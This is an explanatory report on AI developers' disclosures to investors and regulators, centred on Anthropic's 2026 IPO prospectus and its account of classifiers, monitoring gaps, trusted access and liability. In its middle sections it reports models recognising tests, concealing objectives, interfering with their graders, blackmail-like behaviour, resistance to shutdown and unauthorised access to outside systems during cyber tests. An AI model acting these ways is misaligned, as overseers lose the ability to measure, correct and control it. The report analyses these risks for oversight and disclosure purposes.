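# How AI developers disclose safeguards, access limits and liability to regulators and investors

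## What disclosure rules require and who reads the disclosures

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current capability. Examples are OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. These companies disclose a good deal about the dangers of their products, partly because the law requires it and partly because withholding the information could leave them liable in court. The readers of these disclosures include investors, officials who enforce securities law and, more recently, officials who enforce AI safety laws. When Anthropic first sold shares to the public, in November 2026, it put many such statements in a single legal document.

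The disclosures cover safeguards, access restrictions and liability boundaries. A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure meant to stop a model from causing or assisting harm, such as a filter that blocks requests for instructions to make a nerve agent. Developers pair safeguards with misuse monitoring, which means checking how people use their models to detect and stop harmful use. They might close the account of someone who keeps rewording the nerve agent request. An access restriction limits who may use a model or capability, where, or for what purpose. A developer might offer a model's strongest hacking skills only to security teams it has vetted, an arrangement known as a trusted access programme. A liability boundary is the point at which a company says its duty to pay for harm ends, by contract, law or insurance. A contract might cap what the developer owes a business customer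 at the fees that customer paid over the past year.

Investors read these disclosures to learn whether they could lose money, while safety regulators want to know whether the model could hurt other people. Suppose a developer's tests find that its filter misses one in 200 requests for help with a weapon. The company might tell investors that its safeguards may fail and that a failure could lead to lawsuits, lost customers and stricter regulation. It would give the regulator a description of the test, the miss rate, what a malicious user could do with the answers that got through, and the planned fix. Both accounts can be true, but investors who read only the first might not learn the miss rate.

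Harm to others is also a loss to shareholders to the extent that courts would make the developer compensate victims. If contracts, gaps in the law or bankruptcy leave victims with the cost, the developer can honestly omit much of that harm from a document written for investors.

### From confidential draft to periodic reports

To sell shares to the US public for the first time, a company registers them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees securities markets. The registration form, Form S-1, contains the prospectus, the document meant for buyers.

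The review of a company's registration statement usually starts in private. Anthropic announced in a two-paragraph notice that it had confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1 and had not yet set the number of shares or the price. SEC staff then read the draft. According to the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019), they may examine a whole filing or a single issue, and may ask the company for more information or different wording. The company answers by letter, amends the draft where necessary, and can ask the staff to reconsider. The staff concentrate on disclosures that seem to conflict with the rules or that lack explanation or clarity. They do not judge whether the shares are a good investment or guarantee that the disclosure is complete or accurate. A reviewer can ask a developer to explain what its misuse monitoring covers, but the procedure does not include testing that monitoring.

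The SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* requires a company going public to file its registration statement and earlier nonpublic drafts publicly at least 15 days before any road show, the round of meetings at which managers pitch the shares to investors. Squire Patton Boggs' *Securities and Exchange Commission Expands Nonpublic Review Process for Draft Registration Statements* confirms that the SEC kept this interval when it widened the draft procedure in 2025. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October 2026, so its road show could not begin before 10 November. Anyone can compare the drafts with the public version to see which warnings the company added, sharpened or dropped. The first buyers must decide without the staff comments and company replies that would explain those changes, because the SEC releases them no sooner than 20 business days after the registration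 takes effect.

In October, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still left the price and number of shares blank, and its cover carried the standard notice that no regulator had judged the prospectus's accuracy. A company may not sell the shares until the registration is effective. Once it has resolved the SEC staff's comments, it asks the SEC to declare the registration effective, and the SEC gives public notice when it does.

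A listed company must then file an annual report on Form 10-K, quarterly reports on Form 10-Q, and a current report on Form 8-K when certain events occur. SEC staff must review each reporting company at least once every three years. WilmerHale's *SEC Rulemaking Updates Capital Markets Edition* (2026) describes an SEC proposal to let companies replace the quarterly reports with a semiannual report on a new Form 10-S. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) dates that proposal to May 2026 and forecasts final rules from the wider programme in early 2027. Frontier developers release new models several times a year, so a developer that chose semiannual reporting could change both its products and their safeguards between regular reports.

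### Risk factors and the test of materiality

A prospectus discusses misuse mostly in its risk factors, the passages that warn investors of things that could make the investment lose value. Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules for the non-financial parts of a filing, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make an investment in it speculative or risky. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk factors* also requires plain English and places the section near the front of the prospectus, directly after the summary if there is one. The present wording dates from 2020, when the SEC adopted *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105* and replaced "most significant factors" with "material factors". The National Law Review reports that the SEC hoped companies would tailor the section to their own circumstances and write less generic text.

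Risk-factor sections in annual reports have grown much longer than regulators expected. Atkins (2026), in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, recalled that when he voted as a commissioner in 2005 to extend risk factors to annual and quarterly reports, he and his colleagues expected two or three pages on what worried management most. The section is now among the longest in the average annual report. A 2020 amendment required companies to add a summary if the section ran past fifteen pages, but many kept the long version and put a summary on top, and at many large companies the section grew. Anthropic's filing is similarly long. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* put the whole document at 335 pages and cited Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, as saying that companies going public commonly list a great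 many risks. A long list is therefore weak evidence that a company is unusually dangerous.

Disclosure requirements depend on whether a fact is "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding to buy, sell or vote. In *Basic v. Levinson*, a 1988 case about merger talks, the US Supreme Court said that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on weighing its probability against its magnitude, in light of the company's activity as a whole.

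In a hypothetical case, a developer faces a 1% chance that misuse of its model leads to a loss of $200 billion, so its expected loss is 0.01 × $200 billion, or $2 billion. That is about 12% of Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, which looks material on almost any view. But CBS News also reported that investors were expected to value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion, and $2 billion is less than 0.2% of that valuation.

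A 1% chance of losing $200 billion has the same expected value as a certain bill for $2 billion, but a company of this size could plan for the bill. A $200 billion loss equals about six years of revenue at the pace of early 2026 and might force the company to find new capital or fail. The 1% figure is also uncertain. The expected loss is $200 million if the chance is 0.1% and $10 billion if it is 5%, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the chance. Under the legal test, even a safeguard failure that was cheap and quick to repair could matter to a reasonable investor if it prompted a government to halt a product or revealed that managers had overstated their controls.

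Limited liability makes the investor's view differ even more from the regulator's. A shareholder can lose only what she paid for her shares. Once the damage exceeds what the company is worth, a harm ten times larger costs her nothing extra, even though it is ten times worse for everyone else. This is also true of Anthropic, which is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and a stated public purpose, but materiality under securities law still depends on what matters to investors.

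### Liability for what a prospectus contains

SEC staff do not vouch for the accuracy of disclosures, so the main pressure to tell the truth comes from the threat of lawsuits. The central provision is Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, codified as *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*. It lets buyers sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact when it became effective. They can also sue if it omitted a material fact that the rules required or that was needed to keep other statements from being misleading. A developer that wrote "we monitor for misuse" while leaving half its traffic unmonitored would risk a claim over the omission.

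The potential defendants are the company, everyone who signed the statement, its directors, the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) and experts such as accountants for the parts they certified. Most can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the text. The company has no such defence, so it is liable even for an honest mistake. Buyers do not normally have to prove that they relied on the false passage, or even read it, but someone who buys after the company has published twelve months of earnings must prove reliance.

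Damages under Section 11 are based on the fall in the share price. A buyer who paid the $100 offer price and sold at $60 before suing can claim $40. If she had paid $130 on the open market, she could still claim only $40, because the statute caps the purchase price used in the calculation at the offer price. If the company proves that $25 of the fall came from something other than the misstatement, she can claim only $15. She must sue within a year of when she discovered the misstatement, or should have discovered it, and no later than three years after the offering. The company cannot make her waive her right to sue. Someone who was harmed by the model but owns no shares cannot recover anything under Section 11.

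In 1995, Congress created a safe harbour for statements about the future in most filings, now in the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*. In a private lawsuit, a company is not liable for a forecast or a statement of plans if it labelled the statement as forward-looking and included meaningful warnings with it, or if the plaintiff cannot prove that an executive officer knew it was false. The safe harbour would apply to a plan to strengthen monitoring before the next model release, but not to a claim that the monitoring already covers every customer, because that claim describes the present.

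Congress expressly excluded first public offerings from the safe harbour for forward-looking statements, and the safe harbour also protects only companies already subject to periodic reporting. A company going public therefore relies on the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, which lets judges find that adequate warnings kept a forecast from being misleading. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) calls the doctrine an important line of defence where the statutory protection is missing. Because the company is liable even without fault, and the wording of its warnings is one of the few protections it controls, it has an incentive to write them carefully. It also has reason not to publish its forecasts. The law professor Amanda Rose argued in a comment to the SEC that the exclusion suppresses nearly all public disclosure of management projections in first offerings, to investors' detriment.

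The exclusion cannot fully explain long warnings, however. Atkins was complaining about annual reports from companies that the safe harbour does cover, and it gives them a reason to include cautionary language too. He asked whether risk factors exist to inform investors or to build a legal defence, and suggested a remedy for each case: a shared list of common risks that companies could cite instead of writing their own, and protection from liability for failing to mention widely publicised events that affect most companies. AI developers would presumably still warn about misuse of their models under both remedies, because those risks are specific to each company. According to A&O Shearman, the SEC had not yet proposed meaningful litigation reform as of 23 November 2026.

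A developer that has not listed its shares faces lighter disclosure rules. It usually raises money under an exemption from registration, and if it sells only to accredited investors (broadly, institutions and wealthy individuals), the SEC does not prescribe what the documents it gives them must contain. SEC staff do not review these documents, Section 11 liability does not apply, and the documents are usually not public. The ban on fraud still applies. *Private Liability Under Federal Securities Laws* notes that Rule 10b-5 covers fraudulent conduct in the purchase or sale of any security, so lying about safeguards in a pitch to a venture fund is unlawful. But the fund would have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, which is much harder than bringing a Section 11 claim. The statutory safe harbour does not protect private companies, but the bespeaks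 caution doctrine can, so Venable advises putting the warnings in any offering materials.

### Kinds of evidence

Prospectuses and annual reports expose companies to heavy liability, but lawyers write them partly to limit that liability, so a warning about misuse is a poor guide to how likely the misuse is. Researchers who count or classify the wording of many filings can find patterns not visible in any single one, but they are measuring language, much of which is boilerplate. Contracts and insurance policies show who has agreed to pay, but many of the important ones are private, and courts have tested few of their AI clauses.

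Reports required by safety laws deal directly with harm to outsiders, but developers usually write them about themselves. Incidents come closest to a real check because readers can compare what happened with what the company had claimed, but only when someone noticed the incident and made it public. Enforcement and court records can contain evidence that a company would never have volunteered, but they tend to arrive years late, and settlements often end a case before a judge rules on the facts. Share prices and loan terms reflect what investors and lenders do with their money after reading the disclosures. However, prices move for many reasons, and Anthropic's shares have a public trading record only from November 2026.

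## Anthropic's prospectus on safeguards, misuse monitoring and access

More than a quarter of Anthropic's public filing of 26 October 2026 consists of risk factors. KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, counted 93 such pages out of 335. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, cites an Axios count of 69,800 words, about 30% of the text. SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, used 38 pages for its risk factors. Some of Anthropic's extra length covers matters other than safety, including chip factories in Taiwan, the company's reliance on a few large customers, local opposition to data centres and the cost of computing power.

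In its safety warnings, Anthropic usually describes something going wrong, such as a user getting past a filter, and then predicts damage to itself in nearly the same words each time. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* quotes the full wording, harm to "our reputation and brand, business, financial condition, and results of operations", from a warning about AI systems that act before anyone can stop them. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* gives a close variant for any failure to manage safety risks, and KSAT gives a shorter one for models that improve too fast for adequate safety measures. Investors can learn from this wording that each failure could cost Anthropic money, but not which failure would cost the most or which is most likely.

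### Filters and monitoring

Two of the safeguards Anthropic names operate while people use a model. Classifiers are programs that read prompts and answers and block those that look dangerous. Monitoring systems look for harmful use across many messages, such as requests from one account that seem innocent individually but together amount to planning a break-in. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns that people may circumvent these safeguards or inadvertently disable them, and that the safeguards may be out of date.

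Each of these failures needs a different remedy. If an attacker gets a dangerous answer by disguising the request as fiction, the developer can train the classifier on similar disguises. An outdated classifier lacks examples of the newest techniques, so the developer has to keep collecting new ones. If a software change switches the classifier off, there may be no attack to notice, and the developer will find the fault only by checking that the classifier is running.

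Anthropic's examples of criminal misuse include malware, phishing, fraud, attacks on infrastructure and the development of chemical or biological weapons. It cites a hacking campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group that it detected in September 2025, and says that misuse in biology could do even greater harm. The business harms it predicts are lawsuits, regulatory scrutiny and a damaged reputation. KSAT quotes it as warning that a serious incident involving any frontier model could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, so even if Anthropic's own safeguards work, its investors are exposed to failures in its rivals' safeguards.

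The third kind of lapse, in which a classifier does not run, had already happened. In August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report, a separate document on the dangers of its models. Citing that report, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company's biological-weapons classifiers had not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. An investor who read only that safeguards may be inadvertently disabled would not learn that a gap had lasted eleven months and covered 133 million chats.

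Anthropic is more direct about the limits of its monitoring. According to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, the company acknowledges that monitoring does not cover every deployment, inside or outside the company, and may miss subtle or diffuse misbehaviour by its models. Investors learn more from the first admission, which describes a current gap, than from a warning that monitoring "may fail", but they still can't tell whether the gap is 1% of use or 40%.

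Monitoring also has to be quick when the model is an agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, sometimes for days. Anthropic warns, as quoted by NDTV, that agents could delete data, break into computer systems or complete financial transactions "before effective intervention is possible". An employee who reads an alert the next morning may be too late to reverse a payment. Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It then suspended some evaluations.

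### Tests that models can recognise

Before a release, Anthropic tests what a model can do and how it behaves when it has a chance to do harm. It told investors that these tests are becoming less useful. Wang and Soni, who reported for Reuters on a September draft of the prospectus, quote it as saying that models' possible awareness of being evaluated is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

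Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of risky situations when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises half of the tests, the developer measures a misbehaviour rate of 1%. If the next version recognises 95% of them, the measured rate drops to 0.1%, even though the model still misbehaves in 2% of risky situations in real use. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would make the measured rate more precise but no closer to the real one.

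In its October filing, Anthropic described a related problem with measuring alignment, the degree to which a model pursues the goals its developer intends. Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and Anthropic wrote that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result", according to Nolan. International Business Times UK adds that models, including Anthropic's own, have tried to interfere with the mechanisms that grade or oversee them. Some AI systems that assess other models have also misbehaved. Developers use these systems because people cannot read every transcript, so a faulty assessor could affect many results before anyone noticed.

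The business risk is that Anthropic releases a model whose behaviour it cannot adequately verify and then faces incidents, scrutiny and claims. Anthropic also says in its prospectus that models sometimes acquire unexpected capabilities during training, and that these may not be discovered until after release, once they have caused a significant incident.

News outlets disagree about whether the prospectus's blackmail warning describes past behaviour or a future risk. NDTV reports that, according to Anthropic, some models have already shown behaviour "resembling blackmail" to influence people. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* describes the passage as a concern about advanced future systems and says Anthropic does not allege that Claude behaves this way now. The difference matters to investors because behaviour already seen in a test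 is evidence about the product rather than conjecture. It also matters under Section 11, because a company that presents a known event as only a possibility may have omitted a fact needed to keep the warning from being misleading.

### Models that help to build their successors

Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Nolan quotes the company's warning that misaligned behaviour in this internal work could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems or into the training of future models". Safeguards designed for outside customers do not address this risk, because the user is Anthropic itself and the damage may be in work that looks competent.

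If a model writes the software for testing its successor, a small error in that software could make the successor look safer than it is, even if the first model didn't intend this. The successor might then write the next set of tests. CBS News reports Anthropic's warning that flaws passed from one model to later ones would be "difficult to detect or remediate". Human review is the obvious safeguard, but reviewers have less time per change as models produce more code, and there is also less time for evaluation between releases. Anthropic warned that AI development could move beyond its ability to evaluate and safeguard new models.

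It nevertheless treats this automation as essential to its business. In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the filing's core plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI with less and less human work. On his reading, Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. If he is right, Anthropic could remove the risk by keeping its models away from research only if it gave up the plan it expects to compete with. Better review and monitoring could still reduce the risk.

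### Release decisions and who controls them

Tests leave so much uncertain that deciding whether a model is safe enough to release requires judgement, and Anthropic says it regularly makes such judgement calls. According to NDTV Profit, the company cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate or that it will correctly identify which capabilities to restrict.

Waiting for better evidence is expensive for Anthropic because more than 80% of its revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, which would put the share from recent models above $13.5 billion. Hürriyet Daily News also reports that Anthropic told investors its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that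 accept no such limits. The draft that Wang and Soni reviewed describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. They note that Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace its development. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators voluntarily but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

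None of this shows that Anthropic has released a model it believed to be unsafe. It does show that managers have a financial reason to resolve doubtful cases in favour of release, so it matters who can overrule them. The cover pages of Anthropic's filing set out an unusual division of votes:

| Share class | Holder | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class A | The public and other investors | One vote per share |
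| Class N | Mainly strategic business partners | No vote unless the law requires one |
| Class T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the directors who make up a majority of the board |
| Class F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters |
| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters |

Class A shareholders could not outvote the founders even if they all voted together, so they could not force managers to drop a safeguard that hurts sales, or to keep one. Outside pressure for safety has to come through the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, which the company created to help it balance profit against its public purpose. The Trust can replace a majority of the directors. The prospectus's cover describes this power but mentions no veto over individual releases.

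Mowshowitz thinks the Trust is weaker than it looks, because the founders and employees together can overrule it. He also thinks its members make it a good governance body but not an AI safety body, although Anthropic says the trustees are meant to include people with expertise in AI safety. For now, then, the founders' judgement is the main control on release. Investors can learn from the prospectus who holds that power, but they have no record of a contested release showing how the founders, the directors and the Trust would use it.

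### Limits on who may use the models

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic also names strict guardrails and trusted access programmes as ways to stop people from misusing its most dangerous capabilities.

The clearest example of how safeguards and access limits fit together is a pair of models from September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, they are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable. Mythos is open only to members of Anthropic's trusted access programmes, with safeguards designed for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. A security researcher can ask Mythos for help that Fable would refuse. But because the underlying model is the same, someone who defeats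 Fable's safeguards might obtain much of what Anthropic reserves for vetted users.

Anthropic warned that its verification of customers varies by access channel, which could limit its ability to keep out malicious users, according to NDTV Profit. Customers can buy access directly from Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If checks are stricter on one channel, someone rejected there may get access through another. The reported warning does not rank the channels or give the share of customers whose identity Anthropic has verified.

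Even a minimum age is hard to enforce. Anthropic requires users to be 18 or older, but it told investors that children who bypass the rule may be more vulnerable to manipulation or overreliance, according to International Business Times UK. Anthropic also warns that models could influence people at risk of suicide, self-harm or violence, and that this could lead to lawsuits and criminal investigations.

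### Data retention as a cost of monitoring

An AI company needs data to monitor for misuse, but many business customers do not want it to keep theirs. In June 2026 Anthropic decided to store all prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days. CNA's *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* reports that the rule applied on every platform, and that Anthropic keeps material for up to two years if its classifiers flag it as breaking the usage policy. Anthropic promised not to train its models on the stored data.

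Storing conversations lets investigators find misuse that was missed at the time. A classifier that runs during a chat can recognise only the techniques it was built to detect. If analysts later discover a new kind of attack, they can search the previous 30 days of stored conversations for earlier uses of it and find the accounts involved. Storage also helps them detect attacks that unfold over several weeks, in which each conversation may not look suspicious on its own.

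Almost immediately, Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined Anthropic's data retention policy, according to reports that CNA relayed. Anthropic had expected some resistance. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes a company report that said the policy would pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI, by contrast, offered eligible customers zero retention in August, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Anthropic discusses the issue on page 49 of its S-1, well into the risk factors.

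It is unclear how much revenue the policy cost. Mowshowitz lists it as one reason Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, along with disappointing models, a strong competitor and possible seasonal effects. Nobody has published figures that separate these causes.

On 23 November, four days after its shares began trading, Anthropic started to move the stored data off its own systems. Customers must still keep prompts and answers for 30 days, but they can do so on their own cloud service and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud provider, makes occasional 15-minute scans for signs of sophisticated attacks. If it finds any, the customer receives an alert with details of the transcript and decides how to respond. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot read the data, its head of safeguards for these models told Metz.

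The new arrangement preserves automated detection but gives up much of Anthropic's ability to investigate. That is a reasonable trade if the attacker is an outsider using a law firm's stolen login, because the firm will want to stop the attack. It works less well if the customer is the attacker. It may also hide an operation spread over several customers, since no single investigator can compare their transcripts. Investors had some notice because Anthropic announced the change in September. But the safeguard that the company described in October as a business risk had changed considerably by the end of November, so readers of a prospectus should not assume that its account of safeguards is still current.

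### The missing numbers

Journalists who searched the filing quote many ways in which a safeguard could fail, but their accounts include no detection rates (the share of harmful requests that a safeguard catches) or false-positive rates (the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags). They also don't report what share of use Anthropic monitors or how quickly it responds to alerts. A risk factor can disclose that Anthropic relies on safeguards that may fail, but not how well they work, because the same warning would be true of a filter that misses one dangerous request in a million and of one that misses half.

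A detection rate alone would not let an investor judge the risk of an incident or the cost of preventing one. Suppose a developer handles 100 million conversations, of which 1,000 are attempts at serious misuse, and its classifier catches 95% of the attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations. It catches 950 attempts and misses 50, but it also flags about 100,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than one alert in 100 is genuine. If the developer makes the classifier less sensitive to spare its reviewers and customers these false alarms, it may miss more attempts. An investor would need both rates, and would also need to know whether the classifier was running on all 100 million conversations.

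A company could reasonably keep some of these figures private. Hackers could use precise results for particular kinds of attack to decide where to concentrate, and a rate measured on last month's attacks may not hold next month. Aggregate figures, or a statement that an outside auditor had checked the figures, would reveal less.

It is harder to see how knowing Anthropic's spending on safety would help attackers. Wang and Soni found no such figure in the September draft, although the company called its safety work "resource-intensive" and said that returns on the investment were uncertain. The closest substitute is outside the prospectus. Anthropic reported in September that safety work used roughly 6% of its computing power for AI research during one sample week in July. That figure excludes salaries and the computing power needed to run classifiers for customers. The week may not be typical,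 and the figure depends on what the company counts as safety work. A full budget would not show whether safeguards are effective, since a company can spend heavily on a filter that is easy to evade, but it would let investors see whether spending on safety kept pace with spending on more capable models.

### Changes between drafts

Comparing drafts could show whether Anthropic's warnings became stronger or weaker during the SEC's review, but there is little public evidence to compare. Anthropic announced the first confidential draft on 1 June 2026 in a notice that included none of its wording. The earliest version whose contents have been reported is the one that reached investors and journalists in September.

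| Version | Reported size | Safety disclosures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2026, confidential draft | Not announced | Wording not announced |
| September 2026, draft seen by Reuters | About 80 of 261 pages on risk | Existential risk, resistance to shutdown, behaviour resembling blackmail, models' awareness of tests |
| 26 October 2026, public filing | 93 or 94 of 335 pages on risk | Existential risk, resistance to shutdown and blackmail again; press reports also cover gaps in monitoring, flaws inherited by later models and unauthorised access during tests |
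| Early November 2026, amendment | Not reported | Reported changes concern third-quarter results |
| 18 November 2026, final prospectus | Not reported | No reported comparison with October |

The risk section grew by about 13 pages between September and October, but the page counts don't show whether its share of the document grew, because Wang and Soni counted only the main body of the September draft, while the October total covers the whole filing. The additional topics in October press reports may also have been in the September draft, since a journalist writing about the leaked draft could have left them out. The reports do show that the most alarming warnings were already there in September and that Anthropic kept them when it filed publicly.

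In early November the company added its third-quarter results. Financial Express reports an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the previous quarter, and repeats familiar warnings about failed training runs and scarce computing power. The final prospectus is dated 18 November, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO*. Section 11 applies to the version that took effect, so the last changes in wording carry the most legal weight, although the press paid most attention to the earlier versions.

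### The dispute over candour

Some critics call the warnings extraordinary, while others think they play down the danger or leave out the people most likely to suffer from it.

Nolan in *Fortune* calls the disclosures perhaps the "wildest" ever from a company seeking to go public, and Hindustan Times uses the same word. The main evidence for this is Anthropic's statement that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Wang and Soni note that few companies, if any, have told investors that their technology might lead to human extinction. Wharton professor David Hsu told CBS News that this was "not an ordinary technology risk" because Anthropic was asking investors to fund more autonomous AI while admitting that the AI's capabilities could advance faster than safety.

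The content is unusual, but much of it was already public. Amodei had publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan notes. After that, Anthropic could hardly leave the subject out of its prospectus without inviting a claim that it had omitted a material fact. Including it also carries legal risk. Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", a line that Chakravorti highlights. The warning about catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic has become more worried. The more specific admissions about unmonitored deployments and models that subvert their graders are better evidence of candour, because Anthropic could have given a general warning about catastrophe without them.

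Mowshowitz makes nearly the opposite complaint. He argues that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as routine, plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and tries to sound like a normal company. The reported wording supports part of this. According to International Business Times UK, Anthropic writes that people inside the company, as well as regulators and others outside it, have raised concerns about catastrophic risk. In that passage, Anthropic discloses the concern without saying whether management shares it. Press accounts quote no probability from the filing, but Wang and Soni report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills humans within a decade at more than 10%.

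His charge that Anthropic treats alignment as routine is less convincing. The tone may be flat, but Anthropic tells shareholders that it may become worse at measuring whether its models are aligned, and that those models help conduct its safety research. These disclosures describe a serious problem with the evidence for its safety claims.

Limited liability also helps explain the brevity, because shareholders can lose only what they invested, and a disaster far smaller than human extinction could wipe that out. Mowshowitz makes a similar point when he jokes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Anthropic therefore has little reason, in a document about investment risk, to distinguish a disaster that ruins the company from one that also ruins the world. Readers who want to know how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is will need a different document.

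Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, makes a similar argument. He says the prospectus treats catastrophe, job losses and rogue agents only as possible costs to Anthropic and leaves out the harm its products could do to everyone else. With Oxfam, he has compiled a register of 103 AI risks that records who bore the harm from each and whether a remedy exists. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills declined through reliance on an algorithm, and a Kenyan worker who had to label disturbing material. He found that Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of human skills.

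The usual reply is that a prospectus exists to inform investors. Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Research, told KSAT that companies must set out their risks clearly so that people can decide whether to invest. That standard does not require Anthropic to list every injury that AI has caused, and Chakravorti does not attribute his three examples to Anthropic's models. An injury to an outsider belongs in the risk factors if it could lead to a material loss for shareholders. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research made that connection in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), saying that the more immediate question for investors was what "model misbehavior" meant for the company's ability to grow.

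The reply defends the prospectus but does not address the complaint that the public has no equivalent. Chakravorti largely accepts the distinction, since he does not ask Anthropic to rewrite its risk factors but proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement". In it, the company would state who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He ties the proposal to Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, because Delaware law already requires such companies to report periodically on how they have served the people their conduct affects. He says Anthropic's reports so far have described effort rather than results.

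## Other developers' filings and what text studies find

Anthropic's rivals have used very different kinds of documents to tell investors about safeguards. SpaceX, which merged with the developer xAI in February 2026, has published a full prospectus. OpenAI has given a private document to investors and a confidential draft to the SEC. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta file annual reports in which AI is one business among several.

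Such documents are easier to compare if readers check whether the company names a specific safeguard (such as a classifier), an incident that has already happened, or a limit on who may use a model or capability, and whether it gives any figure that bears on safety. Outsiders can check these specifics against other evidence, unlike a warning that safeguards "may" fail.

| Document | Specific safeguard | Actual incident | Access restriction | Safety figure |
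| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, prospectus, October 2026 | Classifiers and monitoring systems | Hacking campaign of September 2025; unauthorised access during tests | Trusted access programmes; minimum age of 18 | Four models gained unauthorised access; no detection rate reported |
| SpaceX, warnings about AI output, June 2026 | None; a general reference to testing | Inquiries into sexualised images; past loss of market access | None of its own; limits that others might impose | None |
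| OpenAI, private document, March 2026 | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| OpenAI, early notice to investors | None | None | None | None |

The third row is weaker evidence than the others. Journalists wrote about OpenAI's document mainly because of what it disclosed about Microsoft, and they may have left out any paragraph on safeguards.

### SpaceX on Grok

xAI makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X. In SpaceX's prospectus, both compete for space with rockets and the Starlink satellite internet service. The 38 pages of risk factors in the first public version, which SpaceX filed on 20 May 2026, cover the whole group. In the amended version of 3 June, SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the first three warnings are about the Starship rocket, launch licences and radio spectrum. The two that deal most directly with harmful output from Grok take up about three pages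 between them. Moneywise tallied the warnings and found that two themes dominate, the first of which is Elon Musk himself.

The most specific AI warning is about Grok's "Spicy" mode for generating images and "Unhinged" mode for voice conversations, which make it less restrained. SpaceX says these features give users more flexibility and control, but warns that they increase the risk of nonconsensual or exploitative imagery, among other harms, which could lead to lawsuits, a backlash from advertisers and limits on where it can sell its products. Most of Anthropic's warnings describe a safeguard that fails, while this one describes restraints that SpaceX chose to loosen. Investors can therefore see that management could reduce part of the risk by withdrawing a feature.

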